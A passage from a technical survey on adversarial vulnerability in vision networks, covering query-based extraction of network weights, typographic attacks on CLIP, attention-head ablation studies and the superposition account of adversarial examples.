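The two-input network used earlier to explain proofs, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how this works. Its second unit switches at the point (0.5, 0.5), where f = 1. An attacker who has found this point moves a step of 0.1 in each direction and compares the average of the two outputs with 1:

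| Change | Output after a step up | Output after a step down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| x₂ only | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Both together | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.00 |

On a straight line, the average would be 1. The bend is the same size for x₁ and x₂, so their weights have the same magnitude. The bend disappears when both inputs change together, so the weights have opposite signs. These seven queries show that the unit computes some multiple of x₁ − x₂.

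Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, turned this idea into an attack on whole networks. The attack finds switching points by repeatedly halving a line on which the slope changes. It recovers the first layer, uses the result to work out what the second layer receives, and continues to the last layer. It assumes that:

- the attacker knows the number of layers and units;
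- the attacker can send any numbers as input, not only valid images;
- the network returns its full, unrounded output;
- the network computes in 64-bit arithmetic;
- every activation function is a ReLU.

No query can reveal certain details of a network. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) point out in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that the output does not change when units in a layer are reordered, when a unit's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights halved, or when two units with identical weights and biases are merged. An attacker can therefore recover the weights only up to such changes. Reordering and rescaling matter little for an explanation, because switching off a unit has the same effect in the copy as in the original. Merging can matter, because one unit in the copy may replace two in the original.

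The sign of each unit is harder to find. The bends show that a unit computes a multiple of x₁ − x₂, but not whether the multiple is positive or negative, which determines when the unit is on. In the general case, the 2020 attack had to try every combination of signs, or 2²⁵⁶ for a layer of 256 units. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found the signs of all 2,048 hidden units in a CIFAR-10 network with 1.2 million weights in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. However, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) note in *Navigating the Deep* that this experiment assumed the attacker already had the sizes of the weights, and that in practice the method for finding those had stalled after the third layer. They corrected several of the method's faults and recovered networks with eight hidden layers from queries alone.

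*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to know the number of layers and units. One of its two methods increases the assumed width of a layer one unit at a time. When the assumed width is too large, the weights recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each extra unit. The table compares some of the networks that these attacks recovered.

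| Attack | Inputs | Hidden layers | Outputs | Weights | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 80 | 40 and 20 units | 1 | 4,020 | 370,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 784 | 128 units | 1 | 100,480 | 3 million |
| Liu and colleagues | 3,072 | Eight of 8 units | 10 | 25,104 | 930 million |
| Shen and colleagues | 784 | Two of 64 units | 10 | 54,912 | 8 to 14 million |

Depth makes a network's weights much harder to recover. The eight-layer network needed about 300 times as many queries as the network with one hidden layer, although it has a quarter of the weights. Liu and colleagues recovered 99.9% of the weights that affect the eight-layer network's output, but nearly 98% of its weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. They recovered 90% to 95% in the third to eighth layers. The copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's on about 74% of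 the input range. On a network with 16 units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

Even labels alone can be enough to copy a very small network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, recovered networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained on pictures of digits or clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Labels determine less about a network than scores do, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the label.

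### Why this rarely helps with large models

A standard ResNet-50 would be hard to recover partly because it has 25.6 million parameters, far more than any network in the table. Errors also grow from one layer to the next. In the 2020 attack, an error of about one part in a million in the first layer grew a hundredfold in the second, which prevented recovery of the third without a special correction step. Liu and colleagues still name rounding error as the main limit on their complete attack, even with 64-bit arithmetic.

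Many deployed models use 16-bit arithmetic, in which the next number after 8 is about 8.008. Rounding this coarse can hide the tiny bends in the output that the attack depends on. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, ruled out these query attacks for their own larger convolutional networks because of this rounding and because the attacks work only on relatively small or simple designs.

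The other assumptions also fail for most image services. Liu and colleagues searched inputs between −1,000 and 1,000, but a service that accepts image files limits each pixel to a narrow range. Many services round their scores or return only a few of them. Vision transformers generally use smooth activation functions, which have no switching points to find.

Skip connections, which ResNets use throughout, cause a more fundamental problem because the attack of Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumes that there are none. The function −x + 2·ReLU(x) also equals |x|, so even an attacker who knew that the model had one unit and a skip connection could not tell whether the unit responds to positive or negative inputs. An attacker who wrongly assumed two units and no skip connection would settle on network A even if the model was network B. The attacker therefore also needs to know the network's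 design, which queries cannot always reveal.

### The property and the computation

Controlled inputs can establish which property of the input a model depends on, provided that the alteration changes little else. Without access to the model's weights, an evaluator can show that shuffling small tiles of an image greatly reduces a ResNet-50's accuracy, or that writing a word on an object changes the label the model gives it. This is a causal finding, because the evaluator changed the property and the answer changed with it. It is often all a developer needs, since someone who wants a model to depend less on texture can retrain it on images with altered textures and repeat the test.

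Controlled inputs can show that a classifier depends on local detail, but they do not establish how it computes its decision. Two networks could depend equally on local detail, one through a few units and the other through thousands. The difference matters to a developer who wants to repair the model by changing or removing units, because the same edit could fix one network and break the other. Telling them apart requires access to the units themselves, except in those small networks whose weights a tester can recover through queries.

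## Finding the parts responsible for a failure

Testing whether a unit causes a failure means changing that unit, but a deep network has far too many units to test in every combination, so researchers narrow the search first. A typical investigation has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of inputs, one that the model gets right and an altered version that it gets wrong, and record the activations for both.
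2. Train probes on the activations of each layer to find where the misleading information appears. A probe is a simple classifier that receives only those activations.
3. Rank the parts of the network by how strongly they respond to the alteration.
4. Intervene on the highest-ranked parts, either by ablation, which switches a part off, or by swapping in the activations that it had on the other input.
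5. Check what else the intervention damages, and whether it still works on images that played no part in the search.

One failure of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, is that it often labels a picture by the words written on it.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network. To use it as a classifier, an evaluator writes a caption for each class, and the model picks the class whose caption best matches the image.

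Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined single neurons near the end of CLIP's image network in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Many responded to a subject in any form. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons to have a clear meaning, while another 18% responded to several unrelated things.

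If a neuron responds the same way to an object and to its name, writing the name on a picture of something else may change the model's label. When the researchers overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the study, describes a neuron that responded both to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs. The researchers got the model to label a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron respond. Handwritten text often worked too, so an attacker may need only pen and paper.

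The change is too visible to fit within a small pixel budget, but the animal is still a meerkat. Whether the label is a mistake depends on the task. It might be useful for finding pictures that mention iPods, but it would be wrong for sorting animals.

Looking at neurons one at a time can miss information spread across many of them. OpenAI reports that CLIP could often tell when a photograph came from San Francisco, but that researchers found no San Francisco neuron. An evaluator needs a more systematic search to find every part of the network that carries information about a written word.

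### Where the written word becomes readable

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, searched for the parts responsible for a failure in five CLIP models that use vision transformers. A vision transformer keeps a list of activations for each patch of the picture, plus one extra list, the CLS token, that summarizes the whole picture. The model compares the final CLS token with the captions.

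In each layer, several attention heads move information between these lists. A head gives each patch a weight, takes a weighted sum of the patches' contents, and writes the result into the summary token. A written word can therefore change the label only if information about it moves from its patches into the summary token.

Hufe and colleagues took images from 100 ImageNet classes and wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each. At every layer, they trained two probes on the summary token, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. Each was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations:

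score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.

The object label became steadily easier to decode from layer to layer. The written word was hard to decode in the early layers, but accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network and passed 99% at the last layer of every model. Attention consistently made both labels easier to decode, while the feed-forward network, the other main component of each layer, tended to make them harder to decode. Hufe and colleagues therefore limited their search to attention heads.

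A probe can also learn the wrong thing. In the smallest model, the total weight that one head gave to the patches ranked a random altered image above a random unaltered one 88.7% of the time. A trained linear probe separated the two sets perfectly. But many of the unaltered photographs contained text of their own, and the probe put them in the text-free group, so it had learned to recognise the lettering the researchers added rather than text in general.

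### Information that a network holds but does not use

Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation swapping, usually called activation patching, in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. One of their experiments worked as follows:

1. Run the network on a picture of a square and a rectangle, which it counts as 2, and record the activations.
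2. Run it on the same picture without the rectangle, which it counts as 1.
3. Run the second picture again, but at one layer replace the activations for the square's patch with those recorded from the first picture.
4. See whether the answer moves from 1 to 2. If it does, the swapped activations contained something that later layers use.

In the middle layers, the swap changed the answer to 2, even though the square is the same in both pictures and a probe could barely read the count from such patches. In the last layers, probes read the count from the patches with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping them did not change the answer. Probes could read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only in the last layers.

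Huang and Chang saw the same pattern in 20 pairs of pictures. They used one network and very simple images, so other networks may show smaller mismatches. Swapping activations also did not always move the answer all the way to the other picture's count. In one pair, the first picture had three shapes and the second had only one of them, a rectangle. Swapping in the rectangle's activations from the first picture raised the second picture's count from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

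For CLIP, the last probe's 99% accuracy shows that information about the written word has reached the summary token. It doesn't prove that the word determines the label, because the comparison with the captions might not depend on the directions the probe uses. An evaluator has to intervene on the model to find out whether the word determines the label.

### Ranking the attention heads

The smallest of the five models has 144 attention heads, and the largest has 576. To decide which to test first, Hufe and colleagues scored each head by how much of its attention falls on text. For one image, the score is

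attention on patches that contain text ÷ attention on all patches

and the head's total is the sum over all images. They used 10,000 photographs with little text of their own and added words along the bottom two rows of patches, so they knew where the text was. On a grid of 14 by 14 patches, a head that weighted every patch equally would score 2/14, or about 0.14, per image.

Most heads showed no preference for the text area, but a few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. Probes could easily read the written word only after the layers that contained these heads. This suggests that the heads help make the word readable, but both measurements are correlations.

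The score also leaves out the attention that the summary token gives to itself. A head that gives 60% of its attention to the summary token, 30% to text and 10% to other patches scores 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. A head that gives 96% to the summary token, 3% to text and 1% to other patches gets the same score, although it passes on much less from the picture. The ranking can therefore suggest candidates, but it doesn't measure their effect.

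### Switching heads off

Hufe and colleagues then tested the heads in order of their scores. They ablated each head by setting what it writes into the summary token to zero, leaving the patches' own activations unchanged. They kept a head off if this raised accuracy on the altered images and kept the total drop in accuracy on ordinary images under one percentage point. If ablating a head did not raise accuracy on the altered images, they turned it back on and tried the next. They stopped when an ablation that helped would have broken the one-point limit, or when ten in a row had not helped.

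The table gives the results on the 100 ImageNet classes, with accuracy in per cent.

| CLIP model | Heads switched off | Altered images, all heads on | Altered images, heads off | Change on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.94 | 66.84 | +0.64 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.90 | 72.22 | −0.24 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.08 | 75.34 | −0.34 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.70 | 68.76 | −0.66 |
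| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.90 | 78.64 | −0.34 |

Switching off at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy on the altered images by 17 to 22 points. This is much stronger evidence than the probes or the ranking, because the researchers changed the heads and the failure became less common. The heads account for 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the added words.

### Turning the attack up and down

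Hufe and colleagues also tried adjusting the chosen heads instead of switching them off. They fixed the share of attention that the summary token gives to itself at a value α, and rescaled the attention on the patches to add up to 1 − α. For the head that originally gives 60% of its attention to the summary token, 30% to text and 10% to other patches, the text receives 60% with α = 0.2 and 7.5% with α = 0.9.

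They tried eleven values of α from 0 to 1. Higher values weakened the attack and lower values strengthened it, though the figure caption states the reverse, apparently by mistake. Being able to adjust the attack in both directions is better evidence than ablation alone, because damaging a network might happen to reduce one kind of error but would be unlikely to raise and lower it in step with α.

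The heads may already work somewhat like this in normal use. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B gave more weight to the patches when a picture contained text and more to the summary token when it did not. Some of the unaltered photographs where it gave the patches a lot of weight had watermarks or copyright tags.

### States that a network never enters

An intervention can also mislead by pushing a network into a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose two activations, plotted against each other, always fall on or inside a circle of radius 1 around zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Swapping the first activation from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues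 prove that the same problem arises for almost any shape that natural activations form, if an evaluator tries enough swaps. They also measured the problem in three common kinds of intervention on real networks.

A shift outside the natural range is often harmless. If the next layer's weights map the shift to zero, the rest of the computation stays the same. But the unnatural state may activate a pathway that normally does nothing. The output may then change as the evaluator predicted, but for a different reason, or the network may make new errors on inputs that the evaluator did not test. For example, Network B, the two-route network that computes |x|, returned −3 with one unit off, although it never returns a negative number in normal use.

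Setting a CLIP head's output to zero may create activations the model doesn't normally produce. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, which is some reassurance, since serious disruption would probably have lowered it. Moderate changes to α are safer because they resemble what at least one of the heads does on pictures without text. Grant and colleagues propose another remedy, an extra training term that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones. In one test on a language model, it reduced the shift away from natural activations without making the intervention less accurate.

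### Side effects and new images

Hufe and colleagues chose the heads using ImageNet pictures with digitally added words, then tested them on three new collections of photographs with words on real notes. Accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model and the collection, so the heads respond to more than the lettering used in the search. On ordinary photographs of food and aircraft, accuracy fell by at most 1.74 points.

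They also tested a CLIP model for skin lesions, using one set of medical images to choose which heads to switch off and other sets to test the effect. On one of the test sets, adding words to the images cut accuracy at recognising melanoma from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%.

The main side effect is that the models become worse at reading. When they had to match a picture of a word to the right entry in a list, their accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the altered models only for uses where misleading text is a greater risk than poorer reading.

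Hufe and colleagues tested a much simpler defence, using a text detector to find the words in each picture and blurring them before classification. This worked better than switching off the heads on all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images. Blurring adds a step for every picture, whereas an evaluator has to choose the heads only once, but a developer who only wants fewer mistakes might reasonably prefer it. The stronger reason to find the heads is to learn how the failure happens.

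### What the 2026 studies dispute

In two studies, a team at the University of Virginia questioned how Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads. In July, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argued in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* that attention alone is a noisy guide, because a head can give a text patch a large weight even when the patch adds nothing distinctive.

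Their score also considers what each patch contributes. They choose a random direction among the head's activations and measure Vⱼ, how far the contribution from patch j points that way. The head's total in that direction is F, the average of all the Vⱼ weighted by attention. The effect of slightly raising the attention score for patch j is then

Aⱼ · (Vⱼ − F)

where Aⱼ is the attention that the patch receives. Suppose a head gives a text patch a weight of 0.8 and an animal patch 0.2. If both contribute 1, then F = 1 and both effects are zero, although the attention score for this head would be 0.8. If the text patch contributes 2 and the animal patch 0, then F = 1.6 and the effect of the text patch is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

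Liu and colleagues repeated this for many random directions per head and compared the average positive effect inside the text area with the average outside it. They then took the highest-scoring heads in the last fifth of the layers and redirected all their attention to the summary token (α = 1). The search needed 1,280 unlabeled images and took less than a minute per model.

The failure was concentrated in relatively few heads. On ViT-H, suppressing 15 heads raised accuracy on one set of attacked images from 53.4% to 76.3%, and suppressing just four raised it to 66.5%. Across five models and four test sets, the July study's method was on average 6.1 points more accurate than Hufe and colleagues' method, which the study reran with the same small set of images. A comparison with Hufe and colleagues' published figures is fairer to them because those figures used far more images. The July method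 led by 4.6 points on the three test sets that both report.

In November, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, replaced the random directions with learned ones. For each head, they trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few active features. One of their two scores is the attribution score from July. The other, called clarity, measures how similar the images that most activate a feature are to one another. Clarity is low for a text feature because the labels, posters and watermarks that activate it have little else in common, whereas the pictures that activate a cat feature look alike. Clarity can be computed without added text or class labels.

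The table gives the percentage accuracy in the November study, averaged over five models. RTA-100 has 1,000 images with added or photographed words. Disentangling and PAINT each have fewer than 200 photographs of objects with notes. For the last column, the researchers used an image editor to add signs, billboards and other text to ImageNet pictures.

| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet |
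|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Attribution score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, on the small set of Disentangling photographs, where ViT-H's score rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. The 95% confidence interval for that gain is about 39 to 54 points. Averaged over the five models, the gains range from 15 to 37 points. On PAINT the methods hardly differ, and Hufe and colleagues' published average of 72.2% is higher than either new score.

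According to the abstract, the loss on ordinary images is up to 1%, but the largest model lost 3.3 points with the clarity score. Liu and colleagues reduced this to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong for that image, but this made the gain smaller on most of the attacked images.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the attention ranking "may operate on correlation rather than causality". This is a fair criticism of the ranking but less so of the final set of heads, because Hufe and colleagues kept a head off only if that reduced the failure. A poor ranking is more likely to make their search miss important heads than include irrelevant ones. The new scores also imperfectly predict each head's causal effect. When the November study suppressed heads one at a time, the rank correlation between the clarity score and each head's measured effect was 0.71 on ViT-B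 and 0.40 on ViT-H. A simple gradient ratio that needed no learned features did about as well as the clarity score on ViT-H, and better than the attribution score on both models.

### Checking against random heads

A gain after ablation does not by itself show that the chosen heads were especially responsible for the failure, because ablating random heads can also help. In the November study, Liu and colleagues suppressed 20 random sets of late-layer heads in each model, all the same size as the set chosen by clarity. The best random set for each model raised accuracy on the edited ImageNet images by 12 to 17 points, compared with 13 to 23 points for the chosen heads. On the largest model, the chosen heads beat the best random set by only 0.2 points.

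The random sets were much less reliable. On three of the five models, they lowered accuracy on the attacked images on average, and they lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 4 to 12 points. The chosen heads gave a consistent gain with little damage elsewhere, which is better evidence that they are responsible for the failure than the gain alone.

When the same study replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads stayed almost the same on ViT-B and similar on ViT-H, so the heads seem to detect the look of writing, whether or not it is readable. On ViT-B, even a plain border without text identified the important heads about as well as words did. Some of that model's "text" heads may respond to the edges of a picture, where the researchers had placed the text.

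### Other routes for the same information

A part can contribute to a failure even if removing it alone changes nothing. Suppose two units both respond to a written word, and the network uses whichever activation is larger. The failure disappears only when both units are switched off. Hufe and colleagues' search would skip both, because it tests units one at a time and selects only those that help when switched off alone. Grant and colleagues cite several studies that found redundant circuits of this kind, or parts whose combined effects are hard to list.

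The CLIP results suggest that some information about the text reaches the output by other routes. On ViT-G, the added words lowered accuracy by 36.5 points. Blurring them recovered 32.9 points, so most of the loss came from the words being legible rather than from their covering the object. Switching off 29 heads recovered only 22.1 points, so information about the text probably still reached the summary token through heads the search had left on. After the July study's intervention, the models still chose the written word for 7% to 31% of the images, depending on the model and the test set.

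The routes are harder to block in systems that pass CLIP-style image activations to a language model, which answers questions about the image. Many of these systems use the activations of every patch, not just a summary token. Hufe and colleagues warned that their defence might not help in such systems, because it doesn't change the patch activations.

The November study tested this by setting the whole output of the chosen heads to zero in three such systems. Accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose by about 1 to 2 points on Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL. On two of the three sets of attacked images for Gemma 3, zeroing random heads worked as well as zeroing the chosen ones. On the third system, InternVL3.5, the number of correct answers changed by no more than three out of 3,166. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search on InternVL3.5, the second search selected largely different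 heads in the deepest layer, which suggests that the system has no single small set of heads to find.

### An attacker who knows about the missing heads

None of the three studies tested an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of which heads are turned off. Hufe and colleagues call such a test "not feasible" because word choice is discrete and has no gradient. That is a weak reason to omit it, because an attacker without gradients can try different words, fonts, sizes and positions and keep whatever works, as Square Attack does with coloured squares. The altered network also still has gradients with respect to the input pixels, so an attacker could use projected gradient descent to adjust the colours of a note or sticker.

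In the November study, Liu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that an attacker might use very distorted or faint lettering, or text that works through heads with middling scores, which remain on. Their selective version may also be vulnerable because it suppresses a head only when the head's output passes a threshold. An attacker who knew the threshold could try to stay just below it. Until someone runs such attacks, we won't know how much of their accuracy the altered models would keep against an informed attacker.

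### Why small pixel changes are harder to trace

The CLIP failure suits this method because people can understand its cause. An evaluator can name the misleading information, write any word on any picture, and record which patches contain the word. The evaluator needs to know where the text is to compute the attention and attribution scores, and which word to look for to use the probes.

The parts responsible for a failure are much harder to find when the attack is a small-pixel perturbation. The perturbation usually alters every patch, so the share of attention on altered patches is 100% for every head. It may have no meaning that an evaluator could train a probe to detect, and projected gradient descent finds very different perturbations from different starting points. A probe could learn to separate attacked images from ordinary ones, but it might detect traces of a particular attack,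 as the linear classifier did with the added lettering.

Activation swapping can in principle be used on small pixel perturbations too, because an evaluator can record activations for an image and for its adversarial version. Swapping every activation in a layer always transfers the wrong label, since the later layers receive nothing else, so the evaluator has to find a smaller set that also transfers it. The three CLIP studies did not look for such a set for these perturbations, and their success with written words is not evidence that one exists. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that the perturbations exploit faint patterns that do predict the class, the parts responsible may be the ones the network uses to classify ordinary images. Switching them off would then remove the failure but also much of the network's accuracy.

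## Explaining vulnerability from how features are stored

A network's vulnerability to small pixel changes may come from how a whole layer stores information, rather than from a few parts of the network. A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If it stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and several researchers have proposed it as a cause of adversarial examples.

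### How overlapping features interfere

Suppose a layer's activations h are a sum of the features present in an image, where feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and a strength aᵢ. The network can read feature j by taking the dot product of vⱼ and h, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The term aⱼ is the correct reading, and the sum over all features other than j is the interference. Each of these features contributes in proportion to vⱼ · vᵢ, the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of feature j. The cosine is 0 for perpendicular directions, so perpendicular features do not interfere.

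Interference is usually small on ordinary images because each image contains few of the features. A network can also learn a threshold that removes small false readings, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. An attacker can overcome both protections by slightly strengthening many overlapping features at once. One feature with a strength of 0.05 and a cosine of 0.1 with the feature being read adds only 0.005 to the reading, but a hundred such features add 0.5.

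Some overlap is unavoidable in common classifiers. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 activations, so the directions for the classes can't all be perpendicular.

### The most damaging change

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a network with two linear steps. An encoder matrix E turns the input x into a short list of activations, h = Ex. The logit of each class is then the dot product of h with that class's vector w. If an attacker changes the input by δ, the logit of the target class t gains on that of the source class s by

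(wₜ − wₛ) · Eδ = δ · Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

where Eᵀ is the transpose of E, the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped. For a fixed L2 size, a dot product is largest when the two lists point in the same direction, so the best attack is

δ ∝ Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

This is the gradient of the gap between the two logits, so an ordinary gradient attack would also find it. The formula also shows what the gradient consists of. If an input value is evidence for some class, and the encoder stores it along that class's vector, the attacker should change the value in proportion to that vector's overlap with the target class's vector minus its overlap with the source class's vector.

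Take five classes with one input value each, whose vectors lie in a plane, 72° apart. Neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.31 and the others −0.81. To move an input from class 1 to class 2, the attacker should change the five values in these proportions:

| Evidence for | Overlap with class 2 | Overlap with class 1 | Weight in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.31 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| Class 2 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
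| Class 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.12 |
| Class 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 |
| Class 5 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −1.12 |

Classes 3 and 5 have the largest weights although the attack is about neither of them. Together they supply 72% of its effect.

Suppose the evidence for the five classes is (1, 0.6, 0.1, 0, 0.1). The logits are 1.14 for class 1 and 0.86 for class 2, so the network correctly answers class 1. The attacker raises the evidence for class 3 to 0.25 and removes the evidence for class 5, which gives (1, 0.6, 0.25, 0, 0). The logits become 0.983 for class 1 and 0.986 for class 2, so the network answers class 2. Class 1 still has the most evidence, and the attacker has not changed the evidence for class 1 or class 2.

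If the network had five dimensions, it could make the vectors perpendicular, and the weights would be −1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The attacker could then change the prediction only by giving class 2 more evidence than class 1. That would also change the correct answer, so the result would not be an adversarial example.

### Tests in a toy task

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a larger version of this task. Each input is a list of values, mostly zeros, with one or more values per class. The correct class is the one whose values have the largest total, so the researchers could recompute the correct answer after every attack, which is impossible with photographs. The networks had fewer dimensions than classes but still reached more than 95% accuracy.

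Projected gradient descent found changes very close to the predicted ones. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with about 0 for random changes. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the gradient in a linear network is always a combination of the class vectors passed back through the encoder, whether or not those vectors overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues similarly write in their September 2026 review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the attack formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

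Removing the compression is a better test. With as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned perpendicular vectors, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues also measured robust accuracy, in per cent, at an L2 budget of 0.2:

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
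| Five dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The first column of figures falls short of 100%, presumably because the figures also count ordinary mistakes or changes that alter the correct answer.

Adding classes also makes the task harder, which could explain some of the decline along each row. But crowding matters much more than the number of classes, since the network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while the one with eight classes in two dimensions kept 11.1%.

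In another test, the researchers forced one class's vector to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

### Why attacks might transfer

The best attack depends only on the angles between the vectors. Stevinson and colleagues proved that two networks share the same best attack if one network's vectors are a rotated copy of the other's.

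Rearranging the vectors changes the attack. Suppose a second five-class network also spaces its vectors evenly, but in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 around the circle. Like the first, it assigns the original evidence to class 1. In the second network, the change that fooled the first increases class 1's lead over class 2 from 0.72 to 1.00.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled how networks arranged their vectors by changing the training data. When the evidence for different classes was unrelated, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their vectors differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When classes came in pairs that tended to appear together, 33% transferred. When all the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to appear together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Each percentage is an average over 45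 pairs of networks.

This is consistent with the view of Ilyas and colleagues that transfer comes from shared training data, but they attribute the weakness to some patterns in the data being fragile in themselves. Under superposition, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it perpendicular to the directions that decide the class, and fragile in a network where it overlaps with them.

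### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with an extra layer of adjustable width just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they computed two numbers for each class. The first is how strongly the pixel change pushes the class's logit, estimated from the logit's gradient. The second is the overlap between the class's vector and the target's vector minus the source's, which requires only the final layer's weights. They excluded the source and target classes, whose logits the attack changes by design, and measured the correlation between the two numbers across the remaining classes.

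In one example, an attack that changed the predicted class from "truck" to "car" also lowered the "horse" logit and raised the "ship" logit, much as expected from the class vectors. The table gives the average correlations for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255 and the accuracy on unchanged images. The researchers repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50.

| Width of the extra layer | Transformer: accuracy | Transformer: correlation | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: correlation |
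|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 | 94.5% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 | 96.6% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 | 96.3% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 | 97.2% | 0.33 |

The ResNet-50 showed the same trend as the narrowest transformer but lost less than three points of accuracy, while the transformer lost about 31. This rules out the possibility that the transformer's high correlation only reflects a badly damaged network.

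Strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, can also create the effect, without an extra layer. In an ordinary transformer, it reduced the number of dimensions the model effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Part of the decline with width follows from the number of dimensions alone. Both lists come from the same class vectors and differ only in the direction in the narrow layer to which those vectors are applied. An attack has to move roughly towards the target. If its direction were otherwise random, its average cosine with the ideal direction would be 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. The 0.89 at width 2 is well above the random baseline of 0.64, so the attacks do follow the predicted geometry.

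A bigger problem for the theory is that robust accuracy hardly changed. As the layer widened from 2 to 10, the average overlap between the transformers' class vectors fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but robust accuracy rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. If overlap in the last layer caused most of the vulnerability, removing four-fifths of it should have helped much more. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, in step with ordinary accuracy, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that the vulnerability to attacks is not just a lack of capacity. That seems right, but the results also mean that the last layer's geometry predicts which classes an attack disturbs much better than it predicts how easily the attack succeeds.

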